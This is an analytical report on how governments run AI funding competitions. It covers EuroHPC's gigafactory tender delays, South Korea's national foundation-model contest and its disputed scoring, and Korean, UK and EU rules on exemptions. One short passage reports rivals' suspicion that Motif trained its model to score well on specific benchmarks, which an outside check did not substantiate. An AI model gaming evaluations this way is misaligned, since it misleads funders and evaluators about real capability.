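On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, so that all states could complete their budget procedures and submit their commitments (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Anyone who had already submitted a bid in either lot had to resubmit it through a new link.

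On 25 November, EuroHPC JU postponed the Lot 2 deadline from 3 December to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). This time, the delay was meant to give bidders more time to prepare. The number of bidders remains unknown. When a journalist asked about the first delay, Virkkunen called it very regrettable but said that projects worth billions need several countries and companies to work together.

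The extensions changed the rules while the competition was running. They are fairer than the lowered threshold in the Alder example, because each one gives every consortium in the lot more time, including any that had given up. But a consortium whose government had its money ready in October gains little from the Lot 1 extension, and may now face rivals from countries that would have missed the deadline. There are only four places, so some of these rivals could displace bidders who were on time.

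EuroHPC JU had little choice but to postpone if it wanted enough eligible bids, since a consortium cannot enter without its government's commitment. It could have avoided some of the problem by opening the call only after national funding was confirmed, as intended under the regulation. The Commission still plans to announce the winners in early 2027, which leaves little time to assess Lot 1 bids that arrive in February. The €1 billion for phase 1 comes from the EU budget that ends in December 2027, so EuroHPC JU cannot postpone for much longer.

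## Reviewing projects in stages: South Korea's national model competition

South Korea's science ministry chose five AI developers in 2025, gave them computing time, and planned to drop one at each six-monthly review until two were left. The EU, by contrast, will choose its gigafactories once and then hold them to a contract. Reviewing in stages lets the state commit little at first, as at SPRIND, and reassign its chips to the teams that use them best. But the Korean ministry had to keep revising its criteria while the teams were training their models, and most of the later disputes were about criteria it had set late or defined loosely.

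### Five teams and a moving target

The ministry launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies can adapt to their own uses. On 4 August, the ministry picked five of fifteen applicants: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. The project had a budget of about 200 billion won ($150 million), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*.

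ZDNet Korea's *"주사위는 던져졌다"…국대 AI 첫 탈락자, 1차 발표회서 판가름?* reported that all five teams had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months. Such a target does not go out of date the way the EU's minimum of 400 billion parameters did, but it leaves open which models are the best and how to measure performance. In the first round, some of the points came from a comparison with a foreign model of each team's choosing, and LG and Upstage both got full marks. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said in January 2026 that some teams had passed 100% of their chosen targets, but he acknowledged that a gap with the top frontier models remained. Whether a team met the 95% target could therefore depend on the comparison used.

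The main support is computing time. Each team could use about 500 of Nvidia's B200 chips in late 2025, 768 in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half, according to *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026; "Dokpamo" is the project's Korean abbreviation). The ministry values the latest allocation at 40 billion won per team for six months, or about $6.80 per chip-hour. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so each team now gets roughly as much computing in six months as EUROPA gets in a year.

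In 2025, however, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got no government chips because they were leasing chips to the government for the other three teams. SK Telecom supplied 1,024 B200s for LG and Upstage, and Naver supplied 1,024 of the older H200s for NC AI. Because these three teams relied on rivals for chips, and the chips arrived at different times, the first round's scores are a somewhat unreliable guide to which team used its support best.

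### The scoring

Both rounds so far have allotted 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts and 25 for users, but the ministry changed much of what counted within these categories.

| Part | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (40) | 20 for 13 common tests; 10 for five tests against a model the team chose; 10 for tests by NIA, a state agency | 25 for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index; 15 for NIA's tests |
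| Experts (35) | Ten outside experts; 10 points for usability | Ten outside experts; 15 points for usability |
| Users (25) | 49 AI professionals | 49 AI professionals (15); 185 members of the public (10) |

The experts read the teams' technical reports and, in the first round, their training logs. The professionals, who include heads of AI startups, tried out the models. NIA's tests cover mathematics, Korean, long documents, safety and reliability.

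The ministry agreed these criteria with the teams. For the first round, they agreed only in mid-December 2025, four months after the selection and about two weeks before the teams presented their models. By then each team had fixed the size and design of its model without knowing exactly what would earn points. Consultation gives the teams a say in technical questions they understand better than officials do. It also makes it harder for them to complain later, and the ministry has used this advantage more than once.

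### What "from scratch" means

The call for applications defined an independent model as a domestic model whose developer does everything from design to pre-training, the first long training run on general data. It excluded models made by fine-tuning a finished foreign model, which means adjusting it with a little extra training.

The distinction exists because of the weights. A developer who starts from scratch "initialises" them, usually with random numbers, and training gradually turns these into useful values. A model's design is often public, and anyone can copy it from a paper. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, so a developer who reuses them also gains the results of another company's data, computing and failed experiments.

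Naver Cloud's model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B, could process images and sound as well as text. It did this with encoders, which convert pictures and recordings into numbers that the language part of the model can work with. Naver took the encoders' weights from existing open models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series, and kept them frozen, meaning unchanged, while training the rest of the model. It reported the reuse in its technical report. In the press briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu said that using external encoders is common, but that using their weights unchanged broke the project's basic requirement.

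Experts disagreed about whether this should matter. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the important question is whether a country has the right to modify and run the model independently. Naver had that right, since the encoders came with no licence restrictions and Alibaba can't take back copies it has released. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought the ministry's decision was predictable, because a project meant for critical infrastructure should not carry a risk of technological dependence.

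The ministry's stronger argument was about experience. Ryu said the project exists to let Korean companies learn to build models themselves, and a company that borrows an encoder has not learned to train one. It might then have to wait for Alibaba's next version to improve its own model. This argument justifies the requirement but not the ministry's wording of it. The published definition did not make clear whether a model with a Korean language part and a foreign encoder qualified, since such a model is not a fine-tuned foreign model but was not built entirely by its developer.

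Naver did not ask for a ruling beforehand. After the controversy began, it told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but officials refused to consider this because the evaluation was too far advanced. The ministry could have avoided the problem by requiring each team to submit a short list, at the start, of every component whose weights it planned to reuse. Naver would then have had months to replace the encoder or withdraw.

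Ryu later promised more specific standards, including a score for how much of the training a team has done itself. This would partly replace an eligibility criterion with an award criterion. Teams would no longer fail over one component, but they could make up for a borrowed component by performing better elsewhere.

### Two teams out, one place added

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. LG scored highest, with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Naver was among the top four on points but failed the independence test, and NC AI had the lowest score.

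The ministry had planned to drop one team and continue with four, but it removed both Naver and NC AI. If it had counted Naver's disqualification as the planned elimination, NC AI would have stayed in. Digital Today reported that NC AI had missed a benchmark threshold, but when a journalist asked at the briefing whether a failing mark had existed from the start, Ryu replied that the project was not about simple ranking.

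The ministry then opened the empty place to new applicants, to the ten consortia it had turned down in 2025, and to Naver and NC AI. The press called it a second-chance round. The original plan had not provided for this mid-competition rule change, so 조 and 민 (2026), in *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까*, listed it among the project's main fairness disputes. The three surviving teams had the most to lose. Adding a fourth team reduced their average chance of winning one of the two final places from two in three to one in two. They also missed out on extra chips, which the ministry had intended to divide among them if it found no suitable newcomer.

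Ryu denied favouring any company. He said the aim was to let as many firms as possible learn from using scarce chips, and that picking two winners was only a means to that end. The ministry promised the newcomer the same total time and support as the others and was willing to move its deadline by about a month. An open call was also fairer than reinstating one of the losers, but the change could help only companies able to assemble a team at short notice.

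The large companies Naver and NC AI declined the place within days, as did Kakao, which had lost in the original selection. People in the industry said in The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) that a newcomer would have to catch up with teams that had been working since the previous year, and that the rejected companies had already made other plans. They added that reapplying would tie up staff and risk a second public defeat. For a small company, getting the chips could outweigh these drawbacks, even if it lost later.

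Motif Technologies, a startup that the ministry had also rejected in 2025, won the place. The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* reports that the existing teams were to finish their models by the end of June and Motif by the end of July. Motif had recently raised 24 billion won from investors. At the ministry's later prices, 768 B200s for six months would be worth about 31 billion won, so the public support probably made a large difference to what the company could build. The case for additionality is stronger for Motif than for SK Telecom or LG, which could have paid for the computing themselves.

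The choice of panel was harder to defend. Five of the eight people who selected Motif had judged earlier stages, and three of those five had judged the round that eliminated Naver and NC AI, according to a parliamentary audit reported in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* (최, 2026). If Naver had reapplied, it would have faced some of the people who had just found fault with its model, although experienced judges do apply standards more consistently.

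### Motif's elimination

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif. The decision surprised many people because Motif's model had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined nine difficult tests of skills such as reasoning and coding. Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's model 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. Motif 3 was also the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China.

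The index was worth 25 points, and the ministry appears to have converted the scores in simple proportion:

points = 25 × index score ÷ 100.

Motif's index score of 47 converts to 11.75 points and LG's 31 to 7.75, so Motif's lead shrinks from 16 to 4. The published figures, 11.9 and 7.8, are slightly higher because the index scores above are rounded. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) gives Motif's index score as 47.4, which converts to 11.85.

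최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, reported the scores after the ministry released them:

| | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA tests (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
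| Total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Users rated each model from 1 to 5, and the combined user scores range from 14.1 for Motif to 19.1 for SK Telecom. If the ministry converted these ratings in proportion too, Motif's average was about 2.8 and SK Telecom's about 3.8. That one-point difference in ratings would then add 5 points to the score, more than Motif gained from its 16-point lead over LG on the index.

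#### Was the conversion unfair?

Motif complained that the formula hid real differences in performance. It did compress them, because no model in the world came close to 100 on the index, so much of the 25-point range was out of reach. The ministry could instead have given the best team the full 25 points and the others a proportionate share, as EuroHPC JU does with prices. The published scores make it possible to test this and other methods:

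| Method | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry's | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Best index score gets 25 points | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 | LG |
| Best score gets full marks in every part | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 89.7 | Motif |
| No user scores (out of 75) | 51.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 51.7 | LG |

Changing only the index's scale would have kept Motif in and eliminated LG. But it's hard to justify rescaling one part of the test and not the others. Motif was right that the formula mattered a great deal, but if the ministry had treated all the parts alike, Motif would still have come last, by 0.6 points instead of 3.2.

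#### The user test

At the August briefing, Ryu said that the gaps were so small that no single part had been decisive. That was true of the new public vote, since Motif would have come last even without it. But the bottom row of the table conflicts with his claim, because Motif would have come second without any user scores. Removing the experts' scores would not have saved Motif, so the users' scores were the only one of the three groups that decided the outcome.

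They also knew whose model they were testing. *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry had rejected blind tests since the first round because a user can often identify a model from its answers. That may be true of a professional who asks a model who made it, but it is probably much less true of a member of the public. Hiding the names would at least have made it harder to favour LG or SK Telecom for being familiar. Nobody has shown that such a bias affected the result, and Motif's model may just have been less pleasant to use. The ministry can't rule out bias, because it did not run the blind test that would have distinguished between these explanations.

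The experts gave their highest score to LG, the team with the lowest index score, and Motif asked why. This was partly because the experts were judging plans and likely economic effects as well as performance. 서울신문's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026) reported that the ministry, in explaining the results, praised SK Telecom's large commercial services, Upstage's tests on the Daum web portal and LG's work with international organisations. These are reasonable things to value in a national model, but they are much easier for a company with millions of customers to achieve than for a research startup that entered half a year late.

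#### Had Motif trained for the test?

Motif's rivals suspected that its index score was less impressive than it looked. AfterQuery, an American company that supplies data for improving models in their weak areas, had announced that it was Motif 3's only data partner. Competitors took this as a sign of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on particular tests. Motif answered that it had worked with AfterQuery to improve the model's performance as an agent. One rival suggested that Motif settle the matter by publishing its scores from before and after the cooperation (장, 김 and 이 (2026), in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*).

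The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, to check. The company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, so the ministry deducted no points (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). This was the right decision on the evidence, but the check was limited because Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, not its training data. The ministry was better placed to investigate because the first-round experts had already examined the teams' training logs.

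### The objection and the published scores

Motif at first accepted the result and thanked the government for giving a small startup a chance, saying it could not have built the model otherwise. A week later it objected and asked for detailed scores, the basis of the conversion, the experts' reasons and an account of the user test. The company said it was not trying to get back into the competition and would skip the third round whatever the outcome.

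The ministry's main defence was that it had worked out the criteria with all four teams, and that none had objected when it announced the final version. It had also deliberately raised the weight of usability, because the project is meant to produce models that Koreans use. This defence answers the complaint about the formula well, because Motif could have worked through the formula in advance. But it doesn't address the questions about the experts' reasons or the users' possible bias, which no team could have known before the results.

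Until then the ministry had released the scores only in pieces. On 18 August it gave averages and the gap between first and last place in each category. Two days later, after criticism, it named the leader in each. It published the full table on the evening of 27 August, after Motif asked for it and the other teams agreed. Officials had been cautious because naming the leaders in January had made those companies look better than their scores justified and had stigmatised the rest, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026).

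The concern was reasonable, since 조 and 민 reported that share prices had collapsed after eliminations. But the eliminations are public anyway, so keeping the scores secret mainly prevents outsiders from judging whether the decisions were fair. The full table helped the ministry more than Motif, because it showed that Motif had come last in everything except the index. The ministry could avoid the problem in future by making publication a condition of taking part. It has particular reason to do so because science minister Bae Kyung-hoon came to the post from LG AI Research. Nothing suggests that his background affected the marks, but publishing them in full is the easiest way to show that it didn't.

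The experts' names and detailed marks remained confidential. One competitor defended this by saying that an expert whose name is public cannot judge again, and that Korea has few suitable people. There is some reason to doubt the shortage. According to parliamentary data, NIPA, the agency that runs the evaluation, had 7,521 registered evaluators over five years and never used 57% of them, although most of these probably know little about training large models. In Germany, SPRIND named its jurors without apparent difficulty.

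NIPA dismissed the objection on 10 September. The letter reportedly gave no reasons, and the ministry said it would explain them to Motif separately (김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). A senior official had already said that the review would focus on unfairness in procedure and form, so Motif's questions about the method had little chance of success. The ministry still had a good reason to answer them in public, because the three remaining teams will face similar tests and could have learned from a written decision how officials interpret the criteria.

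### Criteria that go out of date

On the day Motif made its objection public, Minister Bae himself questioned whether evaluation and competition methods from a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI was changing every three to six months. By September, officials were reportedly considering whether to hold the third round at all. The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* quoted an independent lawmaker, Han Dong-hoon, who rejected the explanation that the field had changed. Han argued that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the project began, and that the government had lacked a strategy.

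In October the ministry confirmed that it would choose two of the three teams in mid-February 2027. It is revising its offer of 1,000 chips per finalist because it now wants to concentrate its resources (조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*). Ryu cited a clause in the application guidelines that allows the government to adjust or suspend support depending on its budget. The clause covers only funding, like Innovate UK's clause on exceptional circumstances. The competition's aim has also changed from matching the world's best models to supplying Korean industry and the public sector. The separate 4.7-trillion-won frontier programme now pursues the original aim.

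*LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports that the finalists are to get the first offer to take part in that programme. If they do, the third round will partly decide who gets access to far more money than the competition's own budget. None of the teams knew this when they joined. Naver and Kakao didn't know it either when they declined to reapply in January, and might have chosen differently if they had.

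The teams are already adapting to the last set of scores. LG, which had the weakest benchmark results in August, released K-EXAONE 2.5 in November and reported that performance across 24 measures had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. The new version supports two languages, down from ten. It beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lighter Chinese model, on three of four agent tests, but lost to another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on three of the four.

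Artificial Analysis has also since moved its index from version 4.1.1 to the much harder version 5.0.2. On 2 December the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66, while Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 14, SK Telecom's A.X-K2 9 and LG's K-EXAONE 8, according to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能*, a Chinese summary of a Korean report. A.X-K2 had scored 35 in August. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, but the change shows that a target such as "95%" means little without a specified test and version. On the new index, 95% of the leader's score would be about 63.

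The old conversion would also work badly with the new version. Scores of 14, 9 and 8 would become 3.5, 2.25 and 2 points out of 25, so the most prominent benchmark would separate the three teams by 1.5 points. The user scores or the experts would then almost certainly decide the result. The teams will submit better models in February, but the ministry should test cases like this one before it settles the weights.

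It planned to set another moving target for the third round in consultation with the teams. Experts interviewed for *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) wanted a wider range of benchmarks and a definition of usability that teams would know in advance. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested replacing impressions with repeatable measurements, such as response times and the cost of running a model. Lee would also use a foreign index only as a pass mark or with a weight of 20–30%. Otherwise, Lee argued, Korea would spend its budget climbing a foreign leaderboard. The National Assembly's research service wants the evaluation to consider actual use and market share, but Korea doesn't yet have reliable data on how many companies use domestic models.

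A funder can update a target without changing the rules for teams that have already done the work by revising the criteria only between stages, before the next training run begins. It could then keep the tests, their versions and the conversion formula fixed until the review. If the field moves faster than expected, the ministry can judge the teams by the old criteria and report separately how far they are from the current frontier. It would then know which team best met the criteria and whether the original target was still worth funding.

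## Granting an exception: the legal routes and their tests

South Korea's science ministry cut back its offer of 1,000 chips per finalist under a clause in its own guidelines that covers only the amount of support. Officials usually need a power granted by a legislature to exempt a project from a criterion or to fund a chosen company without a competition. Most of these powers are older than the AI programmes, and they differ widely in how much an official has to prove and who can object.

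### South Korea's preliminary feasibility study

South Korea's main exemption for AI spending applies to ministries, not to the companies they fund. Since 1999, ministries seeking money for a large new project have first had to put it through a preliminary feasibility study. The rule covered projects that cost at least 50 billion won ($37 million) in total, including at least 30 billion won from the state. It has applied to research projects since 2008.

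For a research project, experts assessed the technology, the policy case, and whether the economic benefits would exceed the costs. They weighted each part and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1, and a project normally needed 0.5 to pass. The economic part was the most disputed, because it required forecasting the earnings of a technology that no one had developed yet.

The National Finance Act lists the grounds for exemption. Many are routine, such as school buildings, repairs after a disaster, and defence projects that need secrecy. The broadest covers projects the government considers necessary as national policy, for example to help poorer regions or to respond to an urgent economic or social situation. The ministry must have a specific plan for the project's purpose, scale and method, and the State Council, the president's cabinet, must approve it. The government must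 then report the project and its reasons to the relevant committee of the National Assembly without delay.

Competitors and citizens have almost no way to contest such an exemption. The Assembly can vote to demand a study, but a government with a majority there is unlikely to lose that vote. In 2015 the Supreme Court considered the Four Rivers project, a huge programme of dams and dredging for which the government had skipped studies. It held that a missing study is a fault in the budget and does not by itself make the later project approvals unlawful.

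#### K-Cloud and the seven exempted projects

K-Cloud, a project to build data centres around Korean AI chips, went through the full study and passed in June 2024. By then, details of what the state would fund were public. *K-Cloud Project Utilizing Korean AI Semiconductors Passes Preliminary Feasibility Study* (The Asia Business Daily, 2024) gives a total cost of 403.1 billion won over six years, of which the state would pay 342.6 billion, or 85%. The plan had 28 tasks and two verifiable targets for 2030: a place in the world's top three for computing efficiency, and a 20% share of domestic technology in AI data centres.

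On 22 August 2025 the ministry's evaluation committee exempted seven projects as urgent national policy, five for AI. The Asia Business Daily (2025) lists the AI projects as four regional programmes, in Gwangju, Daegu, Jeonbuk and Gyeongnam, and one to develop AI chips with the companies that would use them. The other two projects were for manufacturing small nuclear reactors and replacing an ocean research ship. The government announced the projects' names and the reason for the exemption, but left the details and total budgets for later.

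Park Ingyu, the official who chaired the committee, said that ministries agreed AI research could not wait even for a moment. That is a fair argument for some AI projects, since a two-year study could outlast the technology it assesses. It applies poorly to the ship, because a ministry can foresee a ship's ageing years ahead. Regional balance is a separate legal ground, so the four regional programmes could have qualified without being urgent.

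Exempted projects still undergo a lighter check, the "adequacy review" of the plan. By law, reviewers examine the long-term cost, the sources of money and whether a cheaper design would do, and the government must take the results into account in the budget. The reviewers can shrink a project but assume it will go ahead, whereas the experts in the full study could also conclude that it shouldn't.

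The timing weakens the review further. The Asia Business Daily's *Mass Exemption of Preliminary Feasibility Studies for R&D Projects* reports that the review took four months for an earlier group of exempted projects. If it took as long in 2025, the results for the seven projects came in late December, after the Assembly's 2 December budget deadline. Lawmakers would then have voted on the money without knowing the reviewers' findings.

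The time saved may also be smaller than the ministry suggested. Digital Today reported that research projects took more than two years on average to pass the full study. But the committee that exempted the seven projects also approved a 940.8 billion won medical-device programme nine months after selecting it for study. That programme is more than twice the size of K-Cloud. The two-year average may include time spent on preparation and waiting. In this one case, an exemption with a four-month review would have saved about five months.

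#### Abolition for research projects

The government decided in June 2024 to abolish the study for research projects, as The Asia Business Daily reported, but this required a change in the law. While the bill was stalled in the Assembly, the ministry achieved much of the same effect by using a power meant for particular projects to exempt six whole fields of research, including quantum technology.

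The Assembly did pass the change on 29 January 2026, and it took effect on 10 February. The study still exists for other kinds of project, such as roads and industrial sites. For research, ministries now face one of two checks, which The Asia Business Daily described when the president's science council approved them:

- A *research-type* project, such as developing an AI model, gets a planning review if it costs 100 billion won or more. Between November and March, reviewers check whether it is urgent, specific and different from existing projects. They compare it with others in the same field, and the ministry revises its plan before asking for a budget.
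- An *infrastructure-type* project, such as a research facility, gets a review at each stage. Officials first approve the start, then the design, and later any major change of plan. The full cost becomes final only when the design is complete.

The staged reviews began on 11 May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Removing the Economic Feasibility Yardstick* (2026). They apply where the state pays at least 50 billion won of the total. They suit AI computing centres better than the old study did, because a ministry no longer has to fix the price of chips years before buying them. Research projects between 50 and 100 billion won, which used to need the full study, now go directly into the ordinary budget process.

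The planning review is quicker but less independent. KISTEP, the institute that carried out the old studies of research projects, used to decide whether a project passed or failed. It will now be a partner in preparing the budget, according to its president, O Taeseok, in The Asia Business Daily's *Introduction of 'Pre-Planning Review' After Abolishing Pre-Feasibility Studies*. O expected ministries to propose more projects as a result, and said the government would report the review results to the Assembly to check overspending. This check could work if the reports include unfavourable findings and arrive before the vote.

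#### The exemptions of August 2026

On 25 August 2026 the State Council exempted a large group of projects outside the new research system from preliminary feasibility reviews. Financial News' *Semiconductor, AI, and Regional Medical School Projects Exempted from Preliminary Feasibility Reviews* (2026) lists a cluster of AI data centres, a programme to commercialise Korean AI chips, a national library of manufacturing data, medical schools and payments to parents. The ministers dealt with 58 bills, decrees and other items at the same meeting, so they can't have spent long on each exemption.

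*3대 메가프로젝트, 예타 빗장 풀렸다…본궤도 속도 빨라질 듯* (김, 2026) reported that the power and water supply for new chip factories would also skip the later, more detailed feasibility study. The largest chip subsidy, 6 trillion won for a cluster in the southwest, depends on the Assembly amending a special law for the region, which at least gives legislators a second decision to make.

In October, opposition lawmaker Kim Do-eup challenged the 6 trillion won figure, saying there was no breakdown of how officials had arrived at it. 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 호남 반도체 '초고속 예타면제' 논란…"6조 산출내역도 없어* reported that the exemption came two months after the government announced the project. Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan confirmed that, to the minister's knowledge, nobody had commissioned a study beforehand, and could not recall a project of this size getting an exemption so fast.

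The minister was reluctant to publish more because the material might give China technical hints. Although this is a good reason to withhold a factory's layout, it hardly justifies withholding how much of the 6 trillion won is for roads, training or suppliers. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the project met the legal requirement for a specific plan.

#### The frontier programme

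It is unclear how the 4.7-trillion-won frontier programme got past this stage. At 47 times the new threshold, it would need a planning review if it counted as a research project. But the regular review ends in March, and the programme grew out of the debate that followed the April preview of Claude Mythos. According to 이, Minister Bae told the Assembly that officials had about a month to prepare the programme before the May budget deadline. Reports on the August cabinet meeting name several exempted AI projects, but not this one.

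There are at least three possible explanations. First, the National Finance Act also exempts loans and other spending for which a study would serve no purpose, and officials may have counted equity as such spending. Second, they may have treated the programme as an enlargement of existing work. 이 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입* describes the chips and data as increases in two existing budget items, from 2.08 to 3.85 trillion won and from 30 to 800 billion won, but 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은* describes the same 4.7 trillion won as a new allocation. Third, there may have been a special review or an exemption that received little attention. The difference matters because only an exemption under the national-policy ground would have obliged the government to give the Assembly its reasons.

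An exemption on that ground would have been difficult to justify, because the law requires a specific plan and the programme was unlikely to have one. Bae told lawmakers on 6 October that he had personally proposed the programme and that it was still at the "ideation" stage, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. The government had put 4.7 trillion won for it in the budget proposal a month earlier.

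The Future Fund, which pays for the programme, had to pass its own feasibility test. By law, officials must check that a new fund has a reliable source of money and would work better than existing accounts. The budget ministry both proposed and reviewed the fund. Segye Ilbo's *[단독] 162조원 미래기금 심사 근거 요구에... “적합” 한 줄짜리 답변 내놓은 기획처* (2026) reported that one ministry department asked another for the review on 21 August, the day the government announced the fund. Ten days later, the second department replied in one sentence that the fund was suitable.

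When the Assembly's budget office asked for the reasoning, it received only these two letters. The office expected the extra tax revenue that feeds the fund to run out from 2029, although almost half of planned project spending would recur every year. The budget minister, Park Hong-keun, answered that the fund has stronger after-the-fact controls than other funds. The Assembly approved the budget, with a smaller fund, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*).

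Local governments can use a similar exemption. North Gyeongsang province wants to put 4 billion won into a 600-billion-won AI data centre in Pohang, an investment that would normally require a local investment review. According to *포항 AI 데이터센터 6000억 '속도전'…지방재정 투자심사 '면제 트랙' 적용* (김, 2026), economic ministers approve the exemption, a specialist body examines the project, and the interior ministry issues the decision. The province is in a hurry because its agreements with the other shareholders and lenders require it to pay by the end of March 2027. The project's backers signed the loan agreement in September and began building. The case shows how a contract can create the urgency that later justifies an exemption.

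### The UK's ministerial direction

In the UK, the most senior civil servant in each ministry is its "accounting officer" and answers personally to Parliament for how it spends money. Before approving a project, the accounting officer must be satisfied on four points:

- *Regularity:* the ministry has the legal power and Parliament's authority to spend the money.
- *Propriety:* the spending meets Parliament's standards of conduct.
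- *Value for money:* the project is better than the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- *Feasibility:* the ministry can carry it out as planned and on time.

If a project fails one of these tests and the minister still wants it, the accounting officer asks for a written direction. Suppose officials expect a £50 million spend on AI demonstrators to bring only £40 million in benefits, but the minister wants to keep a research team in the country. The accounting officer sets out the objection in a letter, and the minister replies with an order to proceed. The accounting officer must then carry out the order, but responsibility for the decision passes to the minister.

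The official sends both letters to the Treasury and to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office and normally alerts Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The ministry also publishes them, though it can wait if early publication would harm the public interest, for example during a commercial negotiation. A competitor cannot appeal against the direction, but it can challenge the award under subsidy or procurement law, and a published letter from the ministry's top official would help its case.

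There is no well-known ministerial direction for AI or supercomputing. The closest precedent is OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company in which the government invested $500 million in 2020. The acting head of the business ministry, Sam Beckett, warned that the state could lose the whole sum without any wider benefit and couldn't confirm that the investment was good value. The business secretary, Alok Sharma, ordered the purchase anyway, citing among other things the benefits of a British stake in space technology. A minister who wanted to rescue an AI developer would probably make a similar case.

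The absence of AI cases doesn't prove that every AI project was good value, because ministers and officials can often settle a disagreement by changing the project. Officials can also approve a whole programme and leave individual choices to the people who run it, as with Sovereign AI's £500 million. Innovate UK says the second phase of its Frontier AI Discovery programme still needs its business case approved, so an objection could arise there.

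The direction is a good model for exceptions because an official who knows the project well writes the objection before anyone knows how the project will turn out. But it covers only the four tests of public spending. If a minister lets in a bidder that missed the eligibility criteria and the accounting officer thinks the bid is lawful and good value, there may be no direction and nothing to publish.

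### Urgency and security in British subsidy law

The Subsidy Control Act has separate exceptions for urgent and security cases. In urgent and exceptional circumstances, the business secretary can lift a public authority's duty to refer its largest subsidies for an outside opinion, if doing so is in the public interest. The authority must still assess the subsidy against the Act's principles. The Act also has lighter rules for natural disasters and economic emergencies, but a shortage of AI chips is unlikely to qualify.

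The exception for national security is much broader. A subsidy given to safeguard national security does not have to meet the Act's ordinary requirements and need not appear in the public subsidy database. A competitor could dispute whether security was the real purpose, but it would first have to find out that the subsidy exists. This matters for general-purpose models because they have both military and commercial uses. An authority could fund a model for the intelligence services and also give its developer an advantage in the market for office software.

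Ordinary grants can also be exempt from individual assessment. Innovate UK runs the Frontier AI Discovery call under a "streamlined" research scheme whose terms the government has already assessed. This is an exemption in the sense used here because it covers every grant that meets those terms. A competitor generally has to challenge the scheme rather than an individual grant.

Procurement law applies when the state buys computing or research instead of subsidising it. Under the Procurement Act 2023, an authority may award a contract directly on listed grounds, including prototypes, a single capable supplier, and extreme urgency that it could not have foreseen. It must normally publish a notice first, so that rivals can go to the High Court before it signs the contract. These rules do not cover contracts that the authority exempts for national security.

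### EU rules on awards without a call

The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs spending from the EU budget, has one list of exceptions for purchases and another for grants. For a purchase, an EU body can use a "negotiated procedure without prior publication", which means that it negotiates with one or more chosen companies without advertising the contract. Three of the grounds could apply to AI:

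The body can grant an exception after a failed call if it received no suitable bids and keeps the original terms largely the same. The second condition prevents it from setting impossible terms, waiting for the call to fail and then offering easier ones to a favoured applicant.

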